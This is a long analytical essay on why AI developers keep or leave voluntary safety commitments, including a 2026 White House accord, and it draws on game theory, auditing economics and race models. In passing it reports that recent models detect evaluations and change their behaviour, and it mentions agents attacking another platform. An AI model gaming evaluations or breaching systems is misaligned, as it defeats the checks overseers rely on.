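A firm can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much one bad signal should raise its suspicion of a rival. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival is cheating on an agreement. Suppose also that cheats miss 80% of reporting deadlines, because they have something to hide or have not done the work, and that honest firms miss 20% through disorganisation. Among 1,000 such rivals, 80 of the 100 cheats and 180 of the 900 honest firms would miss a deadline, so a rival that misses one has an 80 in 260, or 31%, chance of being a cheat. If those 260 firms face another deadline, 64 of the cheats and 36 of the honest firms would miss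 it too, so a rival that misses both has a 64% chance of being a cheat.

If a firm will leave only when it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be cheating, it stays after one missed deadline and leaves after two. One on-time report would bring the chance it assigns to cheating back down from 64% to 31%. This assumes that each miss is separate evidence. If the rival missed both deadlines because the same employee was on leave, the second miss should count for much less.

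Patience matters more in a large agreement. If sixteen honest members each have a one-in-five chance of missing a deadline, there is a 97% chance that at least one misses the first. Members that left at the first sign of cheating would almost certainly destroy an agreement that everyone was keeping. They therefore have good reason to excuse a first missed deadline, although a firm that knows this can miss one on purpose.

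### The value of waiting

Besides being unsure about its rivals, a developer may not know whether a commitment that looks expensive this year will become cheap once the firm learns how to meet it. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck analysed similar choices about building or closing factories in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). When a step is hard to undo and time will bring better information, a firm that acts now gives up the valuable option of deciding later. It can be sensible to keep a loss-making plant open for a while, because prices may recover and reopening a closed plant is expensive.

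The same reasoning applies to an agreement. In this example with invented figures, membership is worth either +30 or −25 a year, forever, and a firm will learn which by staying one more year. The firm discounts the future at 10% a year and cannot rejoin once it leaves.

Suppose first that the developer must make a final decision now. It should stay only if 30 times the chance of the good case is at least 25 times the chance of the bad one, which means the good case must be at least about 45% likely.

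Now suppose the firm stays for one year and then decides. In the bad case, it loses 25 and leaves. In the good case, it gains 30 this year and 30 in every later year, which are worth 30 ÷ 0.10, or 300, today. The firm is risking 25 to gain 330, so staying is worthwhile if the good case is at least about 7% likely. Even a firm that is fairly sure the agreement is bad for it should therefore stay for another year.

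The result depends on how quickly the firm learns and on how final its exit would be:

| What the firm faces | Chance of the good case needed to justify staying |
|---|---|
| It must decide now, for good | 45% |
| One more year inside reveals the truth; it cannot return after leaving | 7% |
| The truth takes three years to emerge; it cannot return | 17% |
| It could watch from outside for a year, then rejoin at a cost worth 100 today | 16% |
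| It could watch from outside for a year, then rejoin free | 45% |

Developers are probably in the lower half of the table. Rejoining looks formally easy, since the White House twice admitted new signatories to the 2023 commitments. Recovering the trust of the other members and of government testers might be harder. A firm outside an agreement can read its published terms and watch what happens to the signatories, but it can't learn how much its own staff would struggle to comply.

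### Rules instead of calculations

These examples assume a firm that works out probabilities and discounts future income. Keohane admitted that no serious study of how governments make decisions finds them doing this consistently, and in chapter 7 of *After Hegemony* he dropped the assumption. He borrowed the idea of bounded rationality from Herbert Simon, who argued that people and organisations have limited time, attention and ability to calculate. They "satisfice", Simon's term for searching only until they find an option that is good enough.

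Rules are more useful to an organisation with limited time and information than to one that could work out the consequences of every decision. A government that routinely follows trade rules does not need to study the consequences of breaking them each time an industry asks for protection. Similarly, managers at a developer with a release checklist could ask before every release whether the promised tests are still in the company's interest, but this would take time and usually lead to the same answer.

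Suppose a full review costs 5 and would change the decision one time in ten, with a gain of 30 when it does. The expected gain is 3, less than the cost of the review, so the firm does better to follow the rule without one. But if a costly surprise raises the possible gain to 200, the expected gain is 20, and the firm should review the decision. Bounded rationality therefore explains rather well why firms accept steady small costs. It explains much less about why they would accept a large one, because a large cost prompts managers to calculate. Even then the rule may keep some influence, because anyone who wants to break it has to argue for an exception.

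### Agreements that allow for surprises

Governments that cannot foresee what an agreement will require of them often make its terms flexible. Nearly all trade agreements have an escape clause, which lets a member suspend an obligation under stated conditions without leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, asked why governments would weaken their own agreements in this way.

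In their model, two countries first bargain over the penalty that either must pay for using the escape clause. They then set tariffs repeatedly, while unpredictable shocks, such as a sudden fall in world prices, change how strongly each country's industries demand protection. A government hit by a severe shock may have to protect an industry even though it wants the agreement to survive. Without an escape clause, it has to break the agreement, and the retaliation may end cooperation altogether. The clause lets it pay the penalty, protect the industry for a while and return to the agreement with its reputation intact. The other country accepts this because it may need to do the same one day.

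The penalty must be neither too high nor too low. In the earlier worked example, delaying a release cost a firm 200 and membership was worth 150, so the firm left. Suppose it could instead suspend its promise for one release by paying a penalty of 100. It would be 100 better off than if it had complied, and it would stay because the penalty is less than membership is worth. In an ordinary year, breaking the promise might gain it only 40, so it would comply rather than pay the penalty. With these numbers, any penalty between 40 and 150 works. Below 40 the firm would suspend its promise every year, and above 150 it would rather leave than pay.

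Governments may suspend their trade commitments more often when doing so is too easy. A country that uses GATT's main escape clause has to compensate the exporters it harms or accept equivalent retaliation. If it instead accuses foreign firms of dumping, meaning selling abroad at unfairly low prices, it can restrict imports without paying compensation. Rosendorff and Milner therefore expect governments to use anti-dumping measures more often than the escape clause, and they cite other economists who call anti-dumping law a poor man's escape clause.

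Under the Seoul commitments, a firm's freedom to revise its own thresholds is something like an escape clause with very little penalty. The firm faces embarrassment at most, and no one verifies that it bears any penalty, as the trade institution does in Rosendorff and Milner's model. A stricter version might let a developer release a model above its threshold only if it submitted to an outside review and published the result. The comparison with trade is limited because a country that suspends a trade concession can compensate the exporters who lose by it, but if a developer suspends a safety promise and the model causes a disaster, the victims may be outside the agreement and impossible to compensate.

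Members can also agree to renegotiate the whole bargain after a fixed term, an arrangement Barbara Koremenos studied in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). States are often unsure how an agreement will divide the gains, and a state that fears a permanent bad bargain may refuse to sign. A fixed term limits that risk and lets states learn how the agreement works before they commit for longer. Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years. Some countries without nuclear weapons had been unwilling to renounce them indefinitely before they knew what the treaty would mean for them. In 1995 the members extended it without a time limit.

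Rosendorff and Milner think planned renegotiation is usually more burdensome than an escape clause, because it reopens every term at once instead of excusing one member for a time. For AI it may be worth the extra effort, because it is uncertain which terms are right as well as which firm will run into trouble, and an escape clause doesn't fix a badly drafted promise. A fixed date for new talks would also give a dissatisfied developer a reason to wait, as in the example of the firm that stays one more year.

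### When information speeds exit

A firm that stays in an agreement to get better information may just as easily leave once it has it. Take the firm that stays for a year to find out whether membership is worth +30 or −25, and suppose that it puts the chance of the good case at 20%. It is right to stay, but four out of five such firms will find that the agreement is bad for them and leave after the year. The value of waiting therefore explains why firms leave late, but it explains a ten-year stay only if what the firm learns keeps being good or it never learns anything. If several firms joined together and learn the same thing at the same time, they may well leave together.

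Clearer evidence about rivals has a similar effect. In the example of the missed deadlines, a firm stayed after the first miss because honest firms missed deadlines too. If better procedures cut the honest firms' rate from 20% to 2%, one missed deadline would raise the estimated probability of cheating from 10% to 82%, and the firm that would have waited for a second miss would leave immediately. Better monitoring should also discourage cheating, so the agreement may still last longer. Which effect is larger depends on how many members were cheating before anyone could detect it.

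Members may also learn that another agreement would suit them better. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argue in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* that states need not gain from an institution at every moment but will abandon it if they do not gain over the long run. Their example is intellectual property, which already had its own international organisation. The countries that produce most patents moved the subject to the World Trade Organization because it was better at enforcing the rules, and no country had to leave the older body. AI developers could likewise remain signatories to the 2023 commitments while putting their effort into the newer accord.

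An agreement can last because its members learn very little about one another. Members who can't establish that a rival has cheated don't have to decide how to respond, and from outside the agreement looks like one that everyone keeps. The White House accord may test this. CNA reports that each signatory is to aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. Rivals will learn nothing from reviews that the firms keep private, but one bad published review could give the other five firms their first solid reason to leave.

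## The case that firms stay because the promises cost little

Sceptics have a simpler explanation for why developers stay in these commitments. They argue that the terms are too vague to break, that nobody checks whether firms keep them, and that they mostly describe what firms already do. They add that signing helps firms ward off stricter laws. If all this is true, a firm gives up almost nothing by staying, and we hardly need its ties to other firms, or its ignorance about them, to explain why it does.

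The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a good test of this account. Its text is very short, and its critics have made all of these complaints about it.

### What the six firms signed

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the accord, and OpenAI's president signed for OpenAI. The text has 308 words, according to the Utah broadcaster KSL. Infosecurity Magazine sets out its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

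1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
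4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the team and the auditor, and to make sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties, names no federal agency to supervise the firms and sets up no certification, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out.

AI Central, an opinion newsletter, complains that the accord requires less than any of the signatories had publicly demanded. Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development and for outside evaluators embedded in the companies, and OpenAI had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California. The newsletter gives no such examples for the other four firms, so its claim is better supported for Anthropic and OpenAI.

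The gap between what these two firms asked for and what they signed suggests that they could easily bear the accord's terms. But the government had to accept the text too, and Trump opposed new rules on AI, so the modest terms may reflect the White House's limits as much as the firms'. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg presented the accord as a first step, saying "this is a start" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

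### Vague terms and hired auditors

A company can hardly break a promise to have "robust" controls if nobody has defined "robust". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomes the accord, asks which agency or document would define the term. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told reporters that the accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that the 2023 commitments contained.

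The outside auditor is the accord's main answer to the complaint that nobody checks whether firms keep their word, and it is partly new. In 2023 the firms promised security testing before release, and the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* specified that independent experts would do part of it. Those experts were to test the models, while an auditor under the accord is to check the company's own safeguards, which would tell an outsider more about whether the company keeps its word.

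But each firm chooses its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Auditors chosen and paid by the plants, as was usual, tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

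Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, wants something similar for AI. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that he thinks the auditors should answer to an independent federal agency.

Even a truthful auditor may struggle to assess an AI model, because recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Full access to a model therefore doesn't guarantee a sound verdict on it. Emissions auditors don't face this problem. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments, and judges the commitments to have the weakest institutional design, though Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement.

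### High compliance with shallow promises

Suppose that all six firms nevertheless comply with the accord. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom explained why this might be poor evidence of its value in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had noticed that states keep most of their treaties even though violators are seldom punished, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. The three replied that states choose which treaties to sign. If they mostly sign treaties that require small changes, they will comply without any threat, and their good record is weak evidence of how they would treat a demanding treaty.

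On this view, the important measure of an agreement is its depth, meaning how much it changes what members do. Suppose a developer would run 10 safety tests before a release without any agreement. If it promises 10 tests and runs 10, it complies fully, but the agreement has changed nothing. If it promises 20 and runs 16, it breaks the agreement, but the agreement has still led it to run six more tests.

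Downs and his colleagues also argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because a member gains more by cheating on them. If the developer spends 3 on each extra test and would lose 30 by breaking the agreement, it will keep a promise of up to ten extra tests. If it would lose nothing, it will keep only a promise that requires no extra tests. The accord's lack of penalties therefore suggests that it is shallow, but doesn't prove it, since customers or officials might impose a loss that the text doesn't mention.

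How much the accord changes depends on what the firms would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe. AI Central claims that every signatory already operates all four layers. But according to KSL, OpenAI told reporters in October that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators, and Meta pointed to its efforts to refine how its board is governed. Nvidia and xAI did not respond. So at least some of the outside checking was not yet in place when the firms signed. They might have set it up anyway after the summer's security incidents, or they might have started early because they expected an agreement of this kind. In the second case, comparing the accord with their practice on the day they signed would understate its effect.

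A bigger problem with using shallowness to explain why firms stay is that a promise that requires nothing extra on the day of signing may require a good deal later. Suppose a developer promises to test every model for four weeks, which it would do anyway. A year later a rival releases a better model, and the developer wants to cut its testing to one week. The promise now requires three more weeks of testing than the firm would choose. This is the kind of case that needs explaining, and the fact that the promise once required nothing extra doesn't explain why the firm would keep it now.

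The sceptics can answer that real promises rarely specify four weeks. A firm that has promised only "robust" controls can test for one week and call that robust. This is a good answer, but it changes their argument. They can explain why firms sign by pointing out that the promises match existing practice, but to explain why firms stay once circumstances change, they have to rely on the vague wording and the lack of checks.

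Shallow agreements can also deepen. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required little of states beyond research and cooperation. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so cooperation and enforcement deepened together, much as Downs and his colleagues would have expected. The AI accord so far has no equivalent of those trade restrictions.

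### Offices without changed practice

A firm can also keep a promise to the letter and go on working as before. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt the departments, procedures and job titles that their society regards as signs of a properly run organisation, because these bring legitimacy and support whether or not they improve the work. When this formal structure gets in the way of daily work, managers keep it for show, let staff carry on informally, and avoid close inspection, which might expose the gap between the structure and the work.

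Developers can adopt the accord in this way because three of its four layers are bodies or appointments: a team, an auditor and a committee. A developer could have all three, hold every meeting on time and never delay a release because of anything they found. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, told reporters that internal teams and hired evaluators can come under undue pressure. In a worrying example that same week, three OpenAI researchers announced that the company had fired them, and wrote that fear and unclear rules were stifling safety work. OpenAI replied that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but if staff believe that raising a problem could get them fired, an oversight team will find fewer problems.

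A commitment made for show can still change what a firm does, because the firm needs people to carry it out. *From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted formal budgeting methods largely for show, while officials went on deciding much as before. But to keep up the appearance of using the methods, the agency had to recruit people who believed in them, and as these recruits gained influence, it began to use the methods. The team that carries out an AI developer's safety commitments will probably attract people who care about safety, and the company may find them harder to ignore than it expected. A single agency is weak evidence, though, and a company can dismiss staff more easily than a government agency can.

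### Signing to ward off a law

The sceptics' fourth point is that firms may stay in order to avoid a law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), a study of companies that cut pollution before any law made them. In the model, firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and press for a law, which takes time and money. If consumers organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Firms can avoid the law by cleaning up just enough that campaigning is no longer worth it to consumers.

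Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost the public 40. If firms do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up 60 better off. If firms voluntarily take measures worth 60 to the public, a campaign would gain the public another 40 but also cost it 40, so it has no reason to campaign. If the law would have cost the firms 90 and the voluntary measures cost them 50, the firms save 40, and the public is no worse off than if it had campaigned and won.

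In this example the promise that prevents the law is expensive, but it becomes cheap when campaigning is hard. If campaigning cost 90, measures worth 10 would be enough. Maxwell and his colleagues also found in American data that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. This fits the theory, since strong groups make a campaign more likely, although such states may differ in other ways.

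The example also assumes that the public can tell what the voluntary measures are worth. If firms can make measures worth 10 appear to be worth 60, they can avoid the law at almost no cost. Pre-emption is therefore most worrying where it is hard to verify what firms are doing.

The American experience with AI gives the sceptics mixed support. In the document that announced seven firms' commitments in 2023, the Biden administration also said it was developing an executive order and would pursue legislation. Signing did not prevent the order, which followed within months, but Congress passed no general AI law. According to Duball, the accord fills the gap in 2026 while Congress is at an impasse. Because Trump opposed new rules, a federal law was unlikely soon, and the firms had little to ward off in the short run.

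The firms had more to fear from state laws and public opinion. In September California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, and three-quarters of Americans polled by Reuters/Ipsos worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters she suspects the administration wanted to appear to be listening to these worries without giving up its opposition to regulation. If she is right, the White House used the accord to hold off pressure for a law at least as much as the firms did.

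A developer that hopes to pre-empt legislation wants the agreement to survive, which is slightly different from wanting to keep its own promises. If the agreement holds off a law, every firm benefits, including one that contributes little. Open withdrawal would be conspicuous among six signatories and might revive demands for legislation. A firm with this motive therefore has an incentive to remain a signatory and do as little as possible, as the sceptics predict.

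### The December deadlines

AI Central complained, among other things, that there were no deadlines, but deadlines followed within ten weeks. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October. The task force met representatives of the six firms on 3 December. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) relays Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement".

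The White House published a statement afterwards, which Reuters quotes at some length. *EUA*, a report on the statement in Brazil's Folha de Pernambuco, adds that the firms are to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum. Some of the dates are less certain than others.

| Date | What the firms agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | What the auditor will measure the firm against |
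| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timetable for technical controls | When the controls themselves will be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Who decides whether the standards are high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether a firm that misses the date has broken its promise |

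Hiring an auditor is the firmest of these commitments, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has one. The technical controls are the part most likely to stop a dangerous model, but the firms owe only a plan for them by the end of December and minimum standards a month later.

The firms stressed at the meeting that standards for auditing their controls still need to be developed, so they may hire auditors before anyone has agreed what an audit involves. This order is odd, and it means the first audits will be hard to fail, but it may be sensible because experienced auditors could help write the standards.

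The deadlines are modest evidence against the sceptics' view. Firms that had signed an empty promise would have had no obvious reason to make it more specific, and these firms did so without any new law. But the added terms mostly concern appointments and documents, which cost a large company very little, and Meyer and Rowan would have expected firms to add such terms first.

### Promises as legal exposure

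Breaking a public promise can also carry more legal risk than the promise's text suggests. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the FTC enforces it. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead. The Cato Institute argues that this makes the accord somewhat enforceable, because the FTC could act against a developer that announced safeguards and did not maintain them.

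Enforcement can be slow. A first case usually ends in an order to stop the deception, and the large fines come if the company breaks it. In 2012 Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement.

Vague promises are safer for a company here too. The FTC would find it hard to show that a firm's controls were not "robust", but easy to show that it never hired the auditor it claimed to have hired. The December deadlines therefore increase the firms' legal exposure along with their obligations. Lawyers who understand this will try to keep later terms vague.

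David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, argues more broadly that securities law and other legal powers would penalise companies that ignore problems found by their controls or auditors. An audit report creates a record of what managers knew, which a court could use to distinguish an honest accident from recklessness. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, also had to be careful about what it told investors. Safety advocates replied to Sacks that these laws work only after someone has been harmed, whereas the worst AI accidents have to be prevented. Fear of a later penalty may make a firm more careful now, but it is a poor safeguard against a disaster that would cause more damage than the company could pay for.

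The threat from the FTC is real, but so far it has little to do with the accord. The day after the signing, the agency disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers that had been under way for weeks. According to AI Central, it concerns their disclosures and containment practices after a series of incidents with AI agents. The investigation did not begin with a broken voluntary promise, and neither did a class action against OpenAI that Duball mentions. That suit is over an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, and it alleges a breach of a computer-access statute.

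The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also serves on the president's new AI task force. The Cato Institute worries that, because no sanctions are defined, the government could punish firms with little justification. If so, a developer might stay on good terms with the White House for fear of arbitrary treatment, and staying in the commitments would be more of a burden than the sceptics suppose.

The law on deception also gives a firm that can't keep its promises a reason to leave. If the firm remains a signatory and quietly breaks the terms, as the sceptics expect, it goes on misleading people and can be punished for it. If it withdraws openly, it stops making the promise and can no longer mislead anyone with it.

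### The charge of incumbent advantage

Some critics think the leading developers want safety rules because rivals would find them harder to meet. Ferguson has publicly called the firms' safety campaign a moat, meaning a barrier that protects their position. The idea is older than the accord. When the first White House commitments appeared in 2023, O'Brien and Miller reported that some experts and smaller competitors feared regulation that would favour rich companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

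Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs, after a 1983 article by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. It works best when compliance costs every firm about the same, whatever its size. If audits and an oversight team cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of that revenue on them, while a start-up with $50 million spends 40%. The larger company may gain more from a weakened competitor than it spends on compliance.

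The accord binds only the six firms that signed it, so for now it raises their costs and nobody else's. The charge depends on whether its measures become law. According to the accord's text, they may eventually "make sense to codify into laws and regulations", and AI Central argues that the signatories would then have written rules they already satisfied. The Cato Institute, which is much friendlier to the accord, also objects that smaller firms had no say in terms that courts might one day treat as the industry's standard.

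Legislators can reduce this danger by exempting small developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Exemptions are risky too, because a small developer could still build a dangerous model. Even a rule that helps incumbents may be worth having if it prevents serious accidents. Ferguson's charge is about the firms' motives and doesn't settle whether the controls work.

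If the charge is right, it also changes the sceptics' argument. Safeguards that were cheap for everyone would not keep anyone out, so the barrier must come from safeguards that incumbents have already paid for and newcomers have not. Incumbents would then benefit from staying because they expect to shape a future law. That resembles Keohane's view that membership is worth more than any single costly episode, except that incumbents would benefit at the expense of competitors and perhaps the public.

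### What a free promise would rule out

The strongest version of the sceptics' account holds that the promises cost firms nothing. A single clear case in which a developer lost money because of a commitment, and not because of its own commercial interest, would refute it. Such cases seem to exist, though a firm that delayed a model may have been worried about a lawsuit or a faulty product and cited its commitment to get the credit.

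The milder claim, that promises cost little, is harder to refute because it allows for small sacrifices. A fair test would compare what a firm gave up with what it stood to gain by breaking its promise. It would also compare signatories with similar developers that had promised nothing. If both groups hold back a model after the same bad test result, the promise probably made no difference.

Refusals to sign are also evidence that a promise is burdensome, since a firm should have no reason to turn down one that earns goodwill and demands nothing. Arguments over wording are similar evidence, because a company that sends its lawyers to remove a sentence from a draft presumably expects that sentence to be a burden. Measured compliance is less informative than it looks, for the reason Downs and his colleagues gave, unless researchers also estimate what the firms would have done without the agreement.

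The first useful evidence about the accord will come when an auditor or a board committee objects to a release that the company wants to make. If the company goes ahead and faces no consequences, the sceptics will have been right about that promise. If it waits while its rivals go ahead, that would be evidence against the sceptics, and also against the view that firms keep their promises only while their rivals do.

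## The case that firms stay only while their rivals do

A developer may keep a burdensome safety promise because it expects its rivals to drop theirs if it drops its own. It would then accept a fairly heavy burden while the others kept their promises, and leave soon after one of them left, even if its own burden had not changed. The sceptics' account doesn't predict this, because a promise that places no burden on a developer is just as easy to keep after a rival leaves.

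### Playing the game again

The two firms in the prisoner's dilemma broke the terms because they played only once. Suppose they face the same choice every year. Each keeps the terms until the other breaks them, then breaks them every year after that. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) made repeated games of this kind a popular explanation of why selfish players cooperate when nobody enforces a deal.

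In game theorists' notation, T (temptation) is the 5 a firm gets by breaking the terms while the other keeps them, R (reward) is the 3 each gets when both keep them, and P (punishment) is the 1 each gets when both break them. A firm gives next year's payoff a weight of w, so if w is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 now.

A firm that keeps the terms gets R every year, which is worth R ÷ (1 − w) today. A firm that breaks them gets T this year and P in every later year, which is worth T + wP ÷ (1 − w). Keeping them is at least as good when

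w ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

If a firm gets 5 in a round when it alone breaks the terms, 3 when both firms keep them and 1 when both break them, and one breach ends cooperation for good, then keeping the terms is at least as good as breaking them when the firm values each round at least 0.5 (2 ÷ 4) times as much as the one before. A firm with a weight of 0.9 gets a total of 30 by keeping the terms and 14 by breaking them.

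Such a firm also keeps to the terms when a bad test result lowers its payoff. If the payoff falls from 3 to 2 for one year, the firm needs a weight of at least 0.6 to stay. If the payoff remains at 2 forever, the firm needs at least 0.75. Its weight is 0.9, so in both cases it stays as long as its rival does.

This shows only that cooperation can last. If each firm expects the other to cheat, both will cheat every year, because neither can gain by being the only one to stop. Permanent retaliation also means that one misunderstanding could end the agreement for good. Milder threats deter less. If the firms return to the terms after two years of retaliation, they need a weight of at least 0.62. If they return after one year, no firm is patient enough, because a firm that cheats gains 2 now and loses only 2 a year later.

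### What a race changes

In a race, there may be no next year. One developer may get so far ahead that it no longer cares how the others respond, or a weaker one may run out of money. If each year has a chance q of being the last, a weight of 0.9 falls to 0.9 × (1 − q). Cooperation fails once this drops below 0.5, which happens when q exceeds about 44%. Other difficulties lower that limit:

| Situation | Weight needed | Cooperation fails if the chance of a final year exceeds |
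|---|---|---|
| No surprise; permanent retaliation after one year | 0.50 | 44% |
| A surprise costs the firm 1 unit, once | 0.60 | 33% |
| Retaliation lasts only two years | 0.62 | 31% |
| A breach stays hidden for two years | 0.71 | 21% |
| A surprise costs the firm 1 unit every year | 0.75 | 17% |

A firm that sees a one-in-five chance that this year is the last would therefore keep the terms in normal times and through a one-time bad surprise, but would leave after a lasting one. If both firms knew which year would be the last, they would not cooperate at all. Neither would keep the terms in the final year, so neither would have anything to lose by breaking them the year before, and so on back to the start.

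Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI development may be a perpetual race in which firms keep trying to stay ahead, but that very rapid progress would make it more like a game that firms play once. Firms will act on whichever of these they believe. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that developers' use of AI to build better AI had begun to shorten the time between generations of models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A chief executive who believes this has reason to fear that a rival will soon be too far ahead to punish.

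### A race with one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the extreme case, a race that happens once and has one winner. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

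A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's causes a disaster. What it gets when a rival succeeds depends on "enmity", which runs from 0, when it doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. With capability ranging from 0 to 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
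|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins. Two equally matched teams each win half the time, so cutting safety carries a real risk. With five, each wins only a fifth of the time, but cutting safety still improves its chances about as much. The effect can reverse when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

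When every team's capability is public, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. At an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because if it were any more careful, the second team could profitably cut its own safety and overtake it.

This need not contradict the argument that firms cooperate better when they can see what their rivals are doing. The information in this model is about how strong rivals are, whereas members of a safety agreement need to know whether rivals keep their promises. An auditor could report that a developer had run the promised tests without revealing how good its next AI system was. In practice the two are hard to separate, since the results of a test for dangerous capabilities reveal a lot about a system's strength.

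This result is best read as a description of what an agreement has to prevent, and the percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that skipping all precautions makes a disaster certain and that the teams race only once, so no team can punish another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by building trust, merging or agreeing to be more careful.

### How many firms can hold together

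Most AI safety agreements have more than two members, and a firm outside can benefit from the members' caution without being cautious itself. Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues studied the same problem in cartels in *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983). When a cartel cuts production, an outsider can sell at the higher price without cutting its own production. D'Aspremont and colleagues called a cartel stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Scott Barrett applied this test to pollution treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

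Suppose there are six developers. Being cautious costs a firm 4 and gives every firm, including itself, a benefit of 1.5, perhaps by lowering the chance of an accident that would damage the whole industry.

| Cautious firms | Each cautious firm gets | Each other firm gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 5 | – |

An agreement among three firms is stable. If one left, the other two would each lose 1 by staying cautious, so they would stop too, and the firm that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. A fourth firm would get 2 as a member but 4.5 outside, because the other three would stay cautious without it. The agreement therefore stops at three members, and the six firms gain 15 in total instead of the 30 they would gain if all were cautious.

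The three members stay only because each knows that its exit would end the agreement. An unexpected rise in the cost of caution can do more damage here than in the two-firm game. If the cost rises from 4 to 5, each of the three loses 0.5 and they all stop being cautious, unless a fourth firm foresees this and joins.

Barrett found that a treaty of this kind can have many members only when cooperation gains them little. In the example, if caution cost 8.5, all six firms would be needed to make it worthwhile. None would leave, because any exit would end the agreement, but each would gain only 0.5. All six signatories of the White House accord may likewise be staying because they have little to gain from leaving or from joining. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about shallow promises raises the same suspicion for a different reason.

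### How sure a firm must be of its rivals

In the original prisoner's dilemma, a firm breaks the terms whatever it expects its rival to do. With slightly different payoffs, its choice depends on what it expects. Suppose customers dislike firms that exploit a careful rival, so breaking the terms while the rival keeps them brings a firm 2 instead of 5, while the other payoffs remain 3, 0 and 1. A firm that thinks its rival will keep the terms with probability p expects 3p from keeping them and 2p + (1 − p) from breaking them. It keeps them if p is more than 50%.

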